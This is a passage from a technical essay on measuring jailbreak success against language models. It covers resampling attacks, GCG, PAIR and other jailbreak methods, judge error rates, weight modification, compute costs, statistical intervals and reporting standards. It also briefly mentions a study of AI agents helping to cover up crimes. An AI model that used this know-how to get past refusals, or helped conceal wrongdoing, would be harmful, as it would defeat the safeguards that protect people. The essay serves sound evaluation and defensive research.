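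Monteuuis and colleagues also apply the all-agree rule to new replies. A prompt then qualifies only if all $k$ new replies to it are harmful, which happens with probability $p^k$. With $p = 10\%$ and ten replies, that probability is one in ten billion, while the chance of at least one harmful reply is 65%. The first figure measures how reliably a prompt works, but it is almost irrelevant to an attacker who needs one harmful answer and can discard nine refusals. An appendix to the paper makes the same distinction. A tester can use repeated verdicts to decide whether a particular reply is harmful, and still count the request as broken if only one of its replies is harmful.

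### What the remedies cost

Human review deals most directly with false alarms, and the amount of reading it takes depends on the automatic judge's precision. A reviewer who reads flagged replies in random order until one proves to be a real success will need to read about seven at Granite's average precision of 14%, but only 1.3 at the HarmBench classifier's 79%. Requests that never really succeed take the most reading, because the reviewer has to reject every flag. On Biroli's 20 hardest requests, that would have meant reading nearly 2,900 replies. Human labels also contain errors; Schwinn and colleagues rechecked 90 labels from hired annotators and agreed with 95% of them. To find successes the judge missed, the reviewer also needs to read a sample of the replies it didn't flag, preferably from requests that still seem to have had no successes.

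Requiring two judges to agree takes little extra computation, because the second reads only the replies the first flagged. If each judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless reply once in 10,000, which reduces the false ASR@100 from 63% to 1%. Real judges, however, share some mistakes. In Biroli's audit, the two judges wrongly flagged the same harmless reply about seven times as often as independent errors would imply. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Requiring agreement also misses many more harmful replies. In Biroli's audit, it kept only about 15% of the harmful replies that at least one judge had flagged.

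Setting the judge's temperature to 0 takes no extra compute and makes the verdicts easier to reproduce, but it removes only the random part of the error. A deterministic judge repeats the same wrong verdict on the same text, and every new reply is another chance for a mistake, so false alarms still accumulate with $N$.

A tester can also leave the verdicts alone and correct the estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the one-shot formula for the true rate, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

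$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The correction requires a judge that does better than guessing (TPR above FPR), as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. Estimating the two error rates also requires human labels on both harmful and harmless replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Biroli's audit puts Granite's TPR at about 17% and its FPR at 3.9%, which gives a corrected rate of about 4%. If the FPR were one percentage point lower, the corrected rate would be 11%. Using the same error rates for another model assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models.

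The tester has to correct each request's flag rate before calculating ASR@N, because the final figure soon becomes impossible to correct as attempts increase. With an FPR of 1% and 1,000 attempts, almost every request gets at least one flag whether or not the model ever complied, so the final figure contains almost no information about the model.

Correcting each request's success rate for judge errors requires very precise estimates of the error rates. Measuring an FPR of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 10,000 human labels on harmless replies, and even that margin is larger than the $p$ of many resistant requests. A single average FPR can also be too low for the hardest requests. When Biroli added a uniform false-alarm rate to the fitted model, the best value for Granite was about 0.3%, and the estimated barriers barely changed. But on the 20 hardest requests, false alarms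 made up about 1.4% of Granite's replies.

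## What a success curve says about real risk

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, a success curve only shows how often a model gives a harmful reply. The reply may be wrong or useless. People who have the weights can also get harmful replies in ways that no sampling test measures.

### Private attempts

Success rates over large numbers of attempts matter because nobody can limit how often someone queries a model on their own computer. Each attempt also takes little computation. Beyer and colleagues estimate that a 256-token reply from Llama 3.1 8B takes about 3.8 trillion operations. A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would need about six minutes to generate 10,000 such replies.

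Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested repeated sampling without any jailbreak in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models 10,000 times each at T = 1, always in the same words. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
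| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The lowest figures need some caution, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50,000 would by itself produce a success rate of 18% at this budget. The rates for the two Llama models and Qwen are much harder to attribute to judge error. A model that refuses nearly every request the first time may still comply with most of them if someone keeps asking.

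### Many users and one persistent person

A small $p$ also matters when many people ask only once. If people send $R$ harmful requests with an average success probability of $p$, the expected number of harmful replies is $Rp$. A million requests at $p = 0.0001$ would produce about 100 harmful replies.

ASR@N instead measures how likely one person is to succeed at least once in $N$ attempts. The table divides the same million attempts among different numbers of people, with $p = 0.0001$ throughout.

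| People | Attempts each | Chance that a given person succeeds | Expected harmful replies | Expected number of people who get one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100 | about 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 63% | 100 | 63 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 100 | 1 |

The chance of at least one harmful reply is easy to confuse with the expected number of harmful replies. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues equate the two for a million requests a day, where each request has a probability $p$ of one in a million of producing a harmful reply. The expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one is 63%. Their approximation works only when the expected number is far below 1.

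The expected number of harmful replies depends only on the average $p$, not on the shape of the curve. The two prompt sets described earlier, both with an ASR@1 of 5%, would each yield about 50,000 harmful replies per million requests, even though their success rates after 100 attempts were 99% and 10%. Someone running a service for many users therefore needs an accurate ASR@1 for the requests those users actually send. The rest of the curve describes what a persistent user could achieve.

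A benchmark only roughly estimates that average, because it usually counts every request equally and fixes the wording, whereas users phrase the same request differently. Angell and colleagues had another language model paraphrase 309 of their requests 25 times each. On Llama 3.1 8B, one request had an estimated $p$ of about one in eight million in its original wording and 28% in its most harmful paraphrase. If a million people sent this request, the expected number of harmful replies would be 0.13 if they all used the original wording, but about 10,800 if they used all 26 wordings equally often and only that one paraphrase ever worked.

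Estimating such small probabilities by ordinary sampling would take millions of replies. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered version of the model that complies more often, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i \mid q)}{Q(y_i \mid q)}\,s_i$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to reply $y_i$, and $s_i$ is the judge's mark. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a given harmful reply, that reply gets a weight of 1/1,000. The method can estimate a $p$ of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It requires a version of the model that readily gives harmful replies, and an attacker who had one would have little reason to keep querying the original.

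### People who alter the weights

The main argument against reading the curve as a measure of risk is that refusal tests cover only the version a developer releases. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which describes how OpenAI assessed gpt-oss before releasing its weights. They modified the model so that it refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its scores on general benchmarks. With such a version, the first attempt usually gets a reply, so the curve for the released model no longer matters.

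*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), applies the same reasoning to what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. CAISI tested the model only through prompts and calls the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight release by what a well-resourced group could get the model to do after modifying its weights.

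Most users will never modify a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many lack the skill or the incentive. But Tse and colleagues point out that they don't need the skill, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. This especially weakens the case for very large sampling budgets. A person who can script 10,000 attempts and sort through the results could probably run an altered copy instead and get an answer sooner.

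The same limit applies when a defence lowers the curve. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a new form of safety training reduced the jailbreak success rate on Llama 2 7B after 7,200 randomly reworded attempts from 98% to 14%. This is a large gain against repeated sampling, but we can't infer from it how well the defence would hold up against someone who alters the weights.

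A success curve covers only one route to harmful replies, so it doesn't set an upper limit on the total risk or show how much effort the easiest route takes. It is most relevant to people who can reach the model only through someone else's service, since they can repeat a request but can't change the model.

### From a missing refusal to real help

Most published success curves count either replies that don't refuse or replies with harmful content. A reply that doesn't refuse may still be harmless, and harmful content may be inaccurate. Even an accurate reply adds little if the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

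Nguyen and colleagues show how much those two can differ. In their test with 100 replies to each unchanged request, the 50% success rate came from the Qwen judge. A rule that only looks for known refusal phrases gave 100%, the classifier from Huang and colleagues' study gave 80%, and a person's informal reading gave about 42%. Some of the replies contained words from the request but made no sense. In a separate test, jailbreaks that translated the request into less common languages succeeded 96% of the time by the refusal-phrase rule and 2.7% by the Qwen judge. On one model, 31 of the 50 replies selected for review only translated the request back into English.

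Beyer and colleagues found that harm scores tend to fall into three groups. Refusals score below 0.1, replies that comply but are incomplete or irrelevant score 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful replies score above 0.5. As the GCG attack improved the text it adds to the prompt, refusals became rarer, but the replies that did comply were no more likely to be highly harmful. The choice of threshold also matters, because a threshold of 0.25 would count the incomplete and irrelevant replies as successes.

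These scores don't measure accuracy. A judge that scores how specific and convincing a reply is, like the Qwen judge, can give a high score to a detailed, confident answer that is wrong. CAISI's biology test has a similar limit, because it measures compliance and detail but not correctness. The jailbreaks in that test often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed.

To test accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers instructed Llama 3.1 70B to refuse such questions, then jailbroke it and checked the answers it gave. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

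$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

If a model normally answers 80% of the questions correctly, and 60% of its answers under a jailbreak are correct, the tax is 25%. The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures answer quality separately from how often the jailbreak works.

Jailbreaks seem to reduce performance less in more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's closed Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. The average performance loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Losses were larger on questions that need reasoning than on those that mainly test recall.

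For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues reported the most accurate of ten ways of asking. An attacker without the answer key couldn't make that selection, so they would probably lose more accuracy. Most of the jailbreaks also disguised the request in a cipher, and those that added more text to the prompt usually reduced accuracy more. Plain resampling adds no text, so it may reduce accuracy less. But an answer that a model gives once in 10,000 tries may be unusual in other ways, and none of these experiments graded such rare answers.

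There is less evidence about practical help. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), 88.5% of replies scored low on how directly someone could act on them, and 67.5% scored low on giving access to information. The testers put little effort into getting around refusals, and an average over all replies doesn't show what the best of a thousand would contain. According to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested 14 models and also found that they offered little help, but it considered "uncensored" open-weight models riskier than closed models with safeguards.

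Whether a reply adds anything new depends on what people can already get. On most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability. A success curve doesn't compare a model with what is already available, so two models with identical curves can add very different amounts of risk.

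### The cost of recognising success

To benefit from one harmful reply among $N$, a person has to find it. At $p = 0.0001$, they would have to read about 10,000 replies on average. An automatic judge that raises false alarms only partly solves this problem. Telling which of several harmful replies is correct is even harder.

Suppose that a share $c$ of the harmful replies to a request is accurate. Someone who can check them succeeds if at least one of $N$ attempts is both harmful and accurate. Someone who can't check them has to pick one harmful reply at random:

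$$\text{can check: } 1-(1-pc)^N \qquad \text{cannot check: } c\,\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $c = 30\%$, their chances of ending up with an accurate reply are:

| Attempts | Can check | Cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 26% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 30% |

More attempts hardly help the second person after the first few hundred. If the model can't produce a correct answer, $c$ is zero and more attempts help neither person. Making many attempts is therefore most useful to people who already know enough to judge the answers, and those people may need the model's help least.

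Someone without expertise can choose among a model's answers by taking the most common one. Wallace and colleagues tried this on two biology tests, and using more answers did not improve the results. This method can't pick out a correct answer that the model rarely gives.

In some fields, it is easy to check whether a model's output works. Anyone can judge whether a threatening letter sounds convincing or see whether a program runs. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate well, but if it were 10%, someone with ten tries would have a 65% chance of at least one complete attack and would know when it had worked.

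Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. More attempts raised the chance of success because the task was difficult, not because the model sometimes refused, so a curve of refusals against $N$ would not have measured the difficulty that limited success.

### Which models and requests the curves cover

The evidence on large budgets still comes mostly from small models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, used Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. That is 40 times as many as the largest models in Halder and colleagues' experiments.

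No curve with hundreds or thousands of attempts per request seems to exist for the large open-weight models that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral released in 2026. The same is probably true of Amazon's open-weight model. The closest results use far smaller budgets:

- *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* (2026), which concerns requests that combine text and images, gave Kimi K2.5 five tries at each request.
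- *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports ten replies to a single prompt from each of 16 models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large. It tested whether an AI agent would help to cover up crimes, which is a different question from whether a chat model refuses a harmful request.
- The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* covers 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and some very large, but with only one reply per prompt.

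Large-budget evidence also seems to be missing for large reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Angell and colleagues left them out because of the computing required. The intermediate steps could help a model detect that a request is harmful, or they could add another source of variation between attempts. Without measurements, there is little basis for predicting whether reasoning models have steeper or flatter success curves.

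Results from small models are an unreliable guide to large ones because larger models may refuse more or less consistently, and their answers are probably more accurate when they do comply. A large model with a lower success curve could therefore still give more useful help to an attacker.

The requests are also narrow, since most are short, in English and sent as a single message. Biroli sees no reason to expect the same behaviour in other languages. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reports average success rates of 13% for single messages and 64% for longer conversations across eight open-weight models. Its authors work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. The gap also doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because a conversation gives an attacker more chances to succeed. Even so, it is large enough to make a single-message curve a poor guide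 to longer exchanges.

Tasks that a model carries out step by step with software tools can differ even more. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. Those tasks lacked the openly malicious wording that the model had learned to refuse.

### Decisions a curve can inform

A developer can use a success curve to check whether new safety training makes refusals more reliable or only improves the first reply. If ASR@1 falls but ASR@1,000 stays the same, the training has done little against persistent users. This comparison is useful even if the absolute rates are uncertain, as long as the training doesn't change the model's replies in a way that affects the judge's errors.

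A company that offers an open-weight model as a service can use a success curve to decide how many attempts to allow. For a request with $p = 1\%$, blocking an account after ten attempts keeps one person's chance of success just below 10%. This limit doesn't affect a million people who each ask once. To reduce the expected number of harmful replies, the company has to lower the average $p$ or filter the output. In the example with 100 harmful replies per million requests, a filter that catches 90% of harmful replies would let about 10 through.

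The decision to publish weights needs evidence beyond a success curve. A steep curve can reveal weak safety training, but a flat one does not show that release is safe, because it does not cover modified copies of the model. Before release, the developer has to test what a modified version can do and compare it with what people can already get elsewhere. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners first evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, and that Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

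## How to compare models and report results

Most decisions that use success curves depend on comparing two models, two versions of one model, or two attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues show that these comparisons easily go wrong. In the earlier example from Llama 2 13B Chat, the decoding attack's 89% success rate came from the best of 392 replies per request, while GCG's 31% came from a single reply. With 392 attempts, a request with $p = 1\%$ succeeds at least once 98% of the time, so the gap doesn't show which attack works better per attempt.

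The comparison would have been fairer if GCG had been given the same number of tries. GCG revises its added text over 500 steps, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging one reply to each of 392 of the resulting versions.

### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make success rates comparable. One, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare. The 392-to-1 test fails this condition, as would a medical study that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one. Adding patients to that study would not fix the problem, because it would only make each figure more precise.

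The other condition is measurement validity, which means that the measured rate reflects what the tester wants to know. To check this, the tester first has to state what counts as success, which kinds of requests matter, and what access and resources the attacker has.

The prompt set can make a measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from a set of 160 that other researchers had used to compare jailbreaks. Answering only one of the ten would clearly have violated the OpenAI policy behind the category. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A success rate above 80% on these requests is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

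The choice of judge can also make a comparison invalid. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put one jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both closed models. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, which reversed the models' order.

### The resampling baseline

Researchers usually compare a new jailbreak with a baseline of one reply to each unaltered request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, this baseline had a 31% success rate on the set of 160 requests. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% by sampling 50 replies to each unaltered request, close to the 88% of the best published jailbreak. A jailbreak with a 60% success rate would be almost twice as successful as the usual baseline but less successful than resampling.

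Part of the rise from 31% to 83% may come from the different judge or the higher temperature. Even so, anyone who proposes a new attack can show that changing the prompt helps only by beating plain resampling with the same number of attempts, the same judge and an equally well-chosen temperature.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting two baselines, one with a single plain reply and one with many plain replies. The difference between them shows what repetition adds, and the difference between many plain replies and the same number of attempts with the attack shows what the attack adds.

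### Rankings that depend on the budget

Even when two models get the same number of attempts, that number can change which one looks safer. Beyer and colleagues attacked Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B with GCG, using the first 100 HarmBench requests. With one reply per request, the success rate was 20% on Gemma and 37% on Llama. With 50 replies, it was 87% on Gemma and 79% on Llama. Probably more requests had a small chance of success on Gemma than on Llama. Such requests rarely succeed in one try but often do within 50.

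The reversal doesn't hold for every attack. The next table covers all five attacks in the study. (The paper gives slightly different GCG figures here, but the order reverses in the same way.)

| Attack | Gemma, 1 reply | Llama, 1 reply | Gemma, 50 replies | Llama, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 25% | 32% | 73% | 65% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% | 37% | 84% | 68% |
| AutoDAN | 61% | 71% | 96% | 96% |
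| BEAST | 9% | 21% | 27% | 52% |
| PAIR | 18% | 12% | 44% | 36% |

At any budget, Gemma looks safer than Llama under BEAST, a faster search for added text, but less safe under PAIR. We can't say which of these models is safer without specifying the attack and, for GCG, the number of replies.

The ranking of attacks can also change when each is limited to the same number of replies. On Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight model, Nguyen and colleagues compared a fixed science-fiction template with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. The template succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each, and rewriting succeeded on 64% with up to 25 replies. When both were limited to five replies, the template reached 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting also used one starting point instead of five in the second comparison, so the number of replies explains only part of the fall.

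Near the top of a success-rate curve, comparing the number of attempts needed to reach a given rate can be more informative than comparing the rates themselves. In tests by Feng and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random character changes and a model trained to write jailbreaks had nearly the same success rates after 1,000 attempts, at 97.6% and 98.7%. But the character changes needed 484 attempts to reach 95%, while the trained model needed 320.

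Many attacks also have their own settings. PAIR, for example, requires a tester to choose a system prompt for the attacking model, the number of conversation rounds and the number of parallel searches (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*). Maple, Kumar and Tapwal recommend reporting the best result, the average result, and the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks.

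If two configurations each succeed on 40% of requests, together they may succeed on anywhere from 40% to 80%. The combined figure uses the attempts of both, so it needs to be compared with a baseline that resamples one configuration for the same total number of attempts. The best single result also overstates the attack's success if the tester chose the configuration using the same requests. Choosing it on a separate set of requests avoids this.

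### Counting attempts, tokens or computation

Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG optimisation step on Llama 3.1 8B takes about 330 trillion operations, nearly 90 times as many as a 256-token reply. A run of 250 steps followed by a single reply counts as one attempt, but it uses as much computation as about 22,000 plain replies.

The decoding attack had the advantage of 392 replies to GCG's one. But if the same ratio holds for the 13B model, GCG's 500 steps used roughly 100 times as much computation as those 392 replies.

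The right unit for measuring attack effort depends on what limits the attacker. The number of attempts matters most on a service that blocks accounts after repeated refusals, and it also determines how many replies someone has to judge. Tokens matter when users pay by length. Short refusals cost less than long answers, so a thousand attempts at a request the model nearly always refuses may be fairly cheap. Computation is the limit for someone running open weights on their own hardware.

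Beyer and colleagues estimate the operations for a reply as

$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times (\text{input tokens} + \text{output tokens})$$

If a tester reports the number of attempts and tokens, readers can calculate how much computation plain sampling used. The same amount of computation can take different amounts of time, though. A processor that generates one reply at a time spends much of its time waiting for memory, so repeated sampling is fast only if the software generates many replies together.

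Computation also complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. A reply from Llama 3.1 8B takes about 11 times as many operations as one of the same length from Gemma 3 1B, so 50 replies from Gemma take less computation than five from Llama. Beyer and colleagues divide by the number of parameters when they compare models, so that small models don't look worse just because attacking them takes less computation. This is sensible for judging how reliable the refusals are, but someone with a fixed amount of hardware would still get more tries from Gemma.

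When an attack uses a model to prepare its prompts, reports should count that computation as well as the target's final replies. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, PAIR used a 13-billion-parameter model to revise its prompts, and the rewriting attack used the target model itself.

When Beyer and colleagues shifted computation from optimisation to sampling, some attacks matched their original results with up to 100 times less computation. Sampling 100 to 200 replies was typically most efficient, whereas the original attacks usually sampled one. An attack that appears to need a lot of computation may therefore need much less if the computation is divided better between optimisation and sampling.

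### How uncertain a success rate is

Suppose that an attack breaks 60 of 100 requests. If those requests are a random sample of the kind the tester cares about, the 95% interval is

$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}}$$

or roughly 50% to 70%. On the 50 requests that Nguyen and colleagues used, a rate of 50% has a margin of 14 points either way.

More replies per request reduce only part of this uncertainty. Let $A_i = 1-(1-p_i)^N$ be the chance that request $i$ succeeds within $N$ attempts. A tester who draws $K$ requests at random and makes $R$ separate runs of $N$ attempts on each gets an estimate with variance

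$$\frac{1}{K}\left[\operatorname{Var}(A_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[A_i(1-A_i)]}{R}\right]$$

The term with $R$ comes from randomness in the replies and shrinks as the tester adds runs. The $\operatorname{Var}(A_i)$ term comes from differences between requests, so only testing more requests (a larger $K$) reduces its effect.

The earlier prompt set with equal shares of requests at $p = 0.1$, 0.01 and 0.001 had an ASR@100 of 58%. For samples from such a population, the margins are:

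| Requests | Runs of 100 attempts on each | Total attempts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10,000 | ±9.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 100,000 | ±7.6 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | ±7.3 points |
| 400 | 1 | 40,000 | ±4.8 points |

Ten times as many replies improve the margin by only two points, while four times as many requests halve it.

A tester can get the interval for any $N$ by resampling the requests. A program draws $K$ requests from the list with replacement, keeps all the recorded attempts for each, and calculates ASR@N. It repeats this several thousand times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

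For the first row of the table, resampling only the replies within each request would give a margin of ±6.4 points instead of ±9.7. The smaller margin is correct for a claim about those 100 requests, but too small for a claim about harmful requests in general.

Comparisons between two models are more precise when both are tested on the same requests. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 requests for model A and 50 for model B. If we treat the results as separate samples, the interval for the 10-point difference is −4 to 24 points. But if the attack succeeds on both models for 45 requests, only on A for 15 and only on B for 5, the interval narrows to about 1 to 19 points, because requests with the same outcome on both models cancel out. Resampling can produce this interval if each draw uses the same requests for both models.

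The published averages alone don't show whether Gemma or Llama has the higher success rate under GCG with 50 replies. The 17-point gap with one reply exceeds its margin of error of about 12 points, but the 8-point gap with 50 replies is within its margin of about 10. Results for each request might narrow these margins enough to show which model's rate is higher with 50 replies.

The plus-or-minus formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If none of 100 requests succeeds, it gives a margin of zero, although a true rate of 3% would produce no successes about one time in 20.

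Another approach is to model the differences between requests directly. In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalized linear mixed models for AI tests, which estimate an overall level for each AI model and a difficulty for each test item. According to NIST, this method often quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques when tested with 22 language models on three benchmarks of ability. For jailbreaks, it would need an assumption about how much difficulty varies between requests. A poor assumption could have little effect on the estimate at $N = 1$ but a large one at $N = 10{,}000$, where the result depends on the most resistant requests.

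These intervals do not account for judge errors, a badly chosen prompt set or a run that went wrong. For attacks that learn from earlier tries, the tester also has to repeat the whole attack to see how much its result varies. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their full experiment, so they make no claim of statistical significance.

### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a success rate or compare it with another. The test and model in the last column are invented.

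| Item | Reason | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Another release or numerical precision may give different replies | ExampleChat 8B, March 2026 weights, BF16 |
| Prompt set | Near-duplicates count the same weakness twice | 200 listed requests without near-duplicates |
| System prompt and template | Even a harmless system prompt can change the rate greatly | No system prompt, official template |
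| Decoding settings | They change $p$ for each request | T = 1, no top-k or top-p, 512-token limit, new seed for every reply |
| Wordings and replies per request | Replies to one wording succeed or fail together more often | Original wording, 1,000 replies |
| Stopping rule | Stopping at the first success distorts rates at small budgets | All 1,000 replies drawn for every request |
| Judge and audited error rates | False alarms accumulate with $N$ | A classifier that flags about 0.04% of harmless replies and misses about 5% of harmful ones |
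| ASR at several N | Rankings can reverse | N = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 |
| Successes for each request | Readers can recalculate the curve and compare models on the same requests | 0 successes on 90 requests, 1 on 10, 2 on 20, 20 on 50, and 200 on 30 |
| Intervals | A small difference may be due to chance | 95%, from resampling requests |
| Measured and extrapolated points, marked apart | A forecast depends on the fitted law | Measured up to 1,000, forecast for 10,000 |

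Decoding settings can be ambiguous even when a paper lists them. Nguyen and colleagues report a seed of 0 for their tests on Llama 2. If they had reused that seed for all 100 replies to a request, the replies would have been practically identical. The success rate rose from 0% to 50%, so the seed must have varied. Stating how the seed changed between replies would have removed the ambiguity.

Reports should also note if the judge was used in the attack. Nguyen and colleagues used the same Qwen model to guide PAIR's search and to judge the final results, which may favour replies that this model rates highly. They recommend a separate judge for the final verdict where possible.

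The invented test gives these results:

| N | Requests with a flagged reply | Requests with a confirmed success | 95% interval for confirmed rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.5% | 2.6–4.5% | Measured |
| 10 | 19% | 18% | 14–23% | Measured |
| 100 | 43% | 39% | 33–46% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 70% | 55% | 48–62% | Measured |
| 10,000 | not forecast | 68% | 61–75%, if the fitted law holds | Forecast |

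The judge flagged at least one reply for 140 requests. For 60 of these requests, it flagged only two replies each, so people read all 120 flagged replies. They found no real success for 30 of the 60 requests. This check barely changes the one-shot rate but lowers ASR@1,000 by 15 points. The forecast uses SABER's anchored formula with a fitted α of 0.15.

A fair one-sentence summary would be that 55% of these 200 requests produced at least one confirmed harmful reply when each was sent unchanged 1,000 times at T = 1. "ExampleChat has a jailbreak rate of 55%" would leave out the request set, the number of attempts and the temperature, which readers need to compare it with another model.

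### Official guidance from 2026

Official guidance supports much of this list, although it mainly addresses tests of what models can do. The fullest document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The document explicitly excludes tests of safeguards, even automated tests of refusal, so its advice applies to jailbreaks only by analogy.

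The network advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and to weigh statistical power against cost when choosing the number of test items and trials. It also asks them to record every change they make to the procedure during testing and how it affected the results. A jailbreak report should include this record too, because a tester who tries several versions of an attack and publishes only the best one has made more attempts than the report shows.

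The network separates how responses are scored from how they are generated. Evaluators should always score every model by the same criteria and with the same graders, but whether they should use the same prompts and settings depends on the question. For jailbreaks, running the same attack at the same settings compares how two models respond to it. Finding the strongest attack on each model gives a better estimate of the worst case.

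Using the same graders for every model is necessary, but a judge may still misread one model's replies more often than another's. Differences in judgement can then affect the comparison, although the network says that using the same graders prevents this. A jailbreak report therefore needs to give the judge's error rate separately for each model and attack.

CAISI released NIST's draft, AI 800-2, for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft distinguishes the two sources of variation in the formula above, random replies and the choice of test items, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains. It also suggests publishing results for each item alongside the averages and qualifying any claims.

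The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. They ran each task five times in their own tests of AI agents. Five runs can show whether an agent often behaves inconsistently, but they have only about a 5% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 100 attempts. Jailbreak tests that aim to find rare failures need many more runs.

The draft also encourages evaluators to publish transcripts. The Princeton researchers strongly support this, because a full record of an agent's steps can reveal safety problems that don't show up in final scores. For a jailbreak test, publishing transcripts would mean publishing the harmful replies. Nguyen and colleagues advise keeping the information needed for an audit while handling sensitive outputs appropriately. A tester could do this by publishing the settings, length and verdict for every reply, and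 showing the full text only to reviewers who need it to check the judge.
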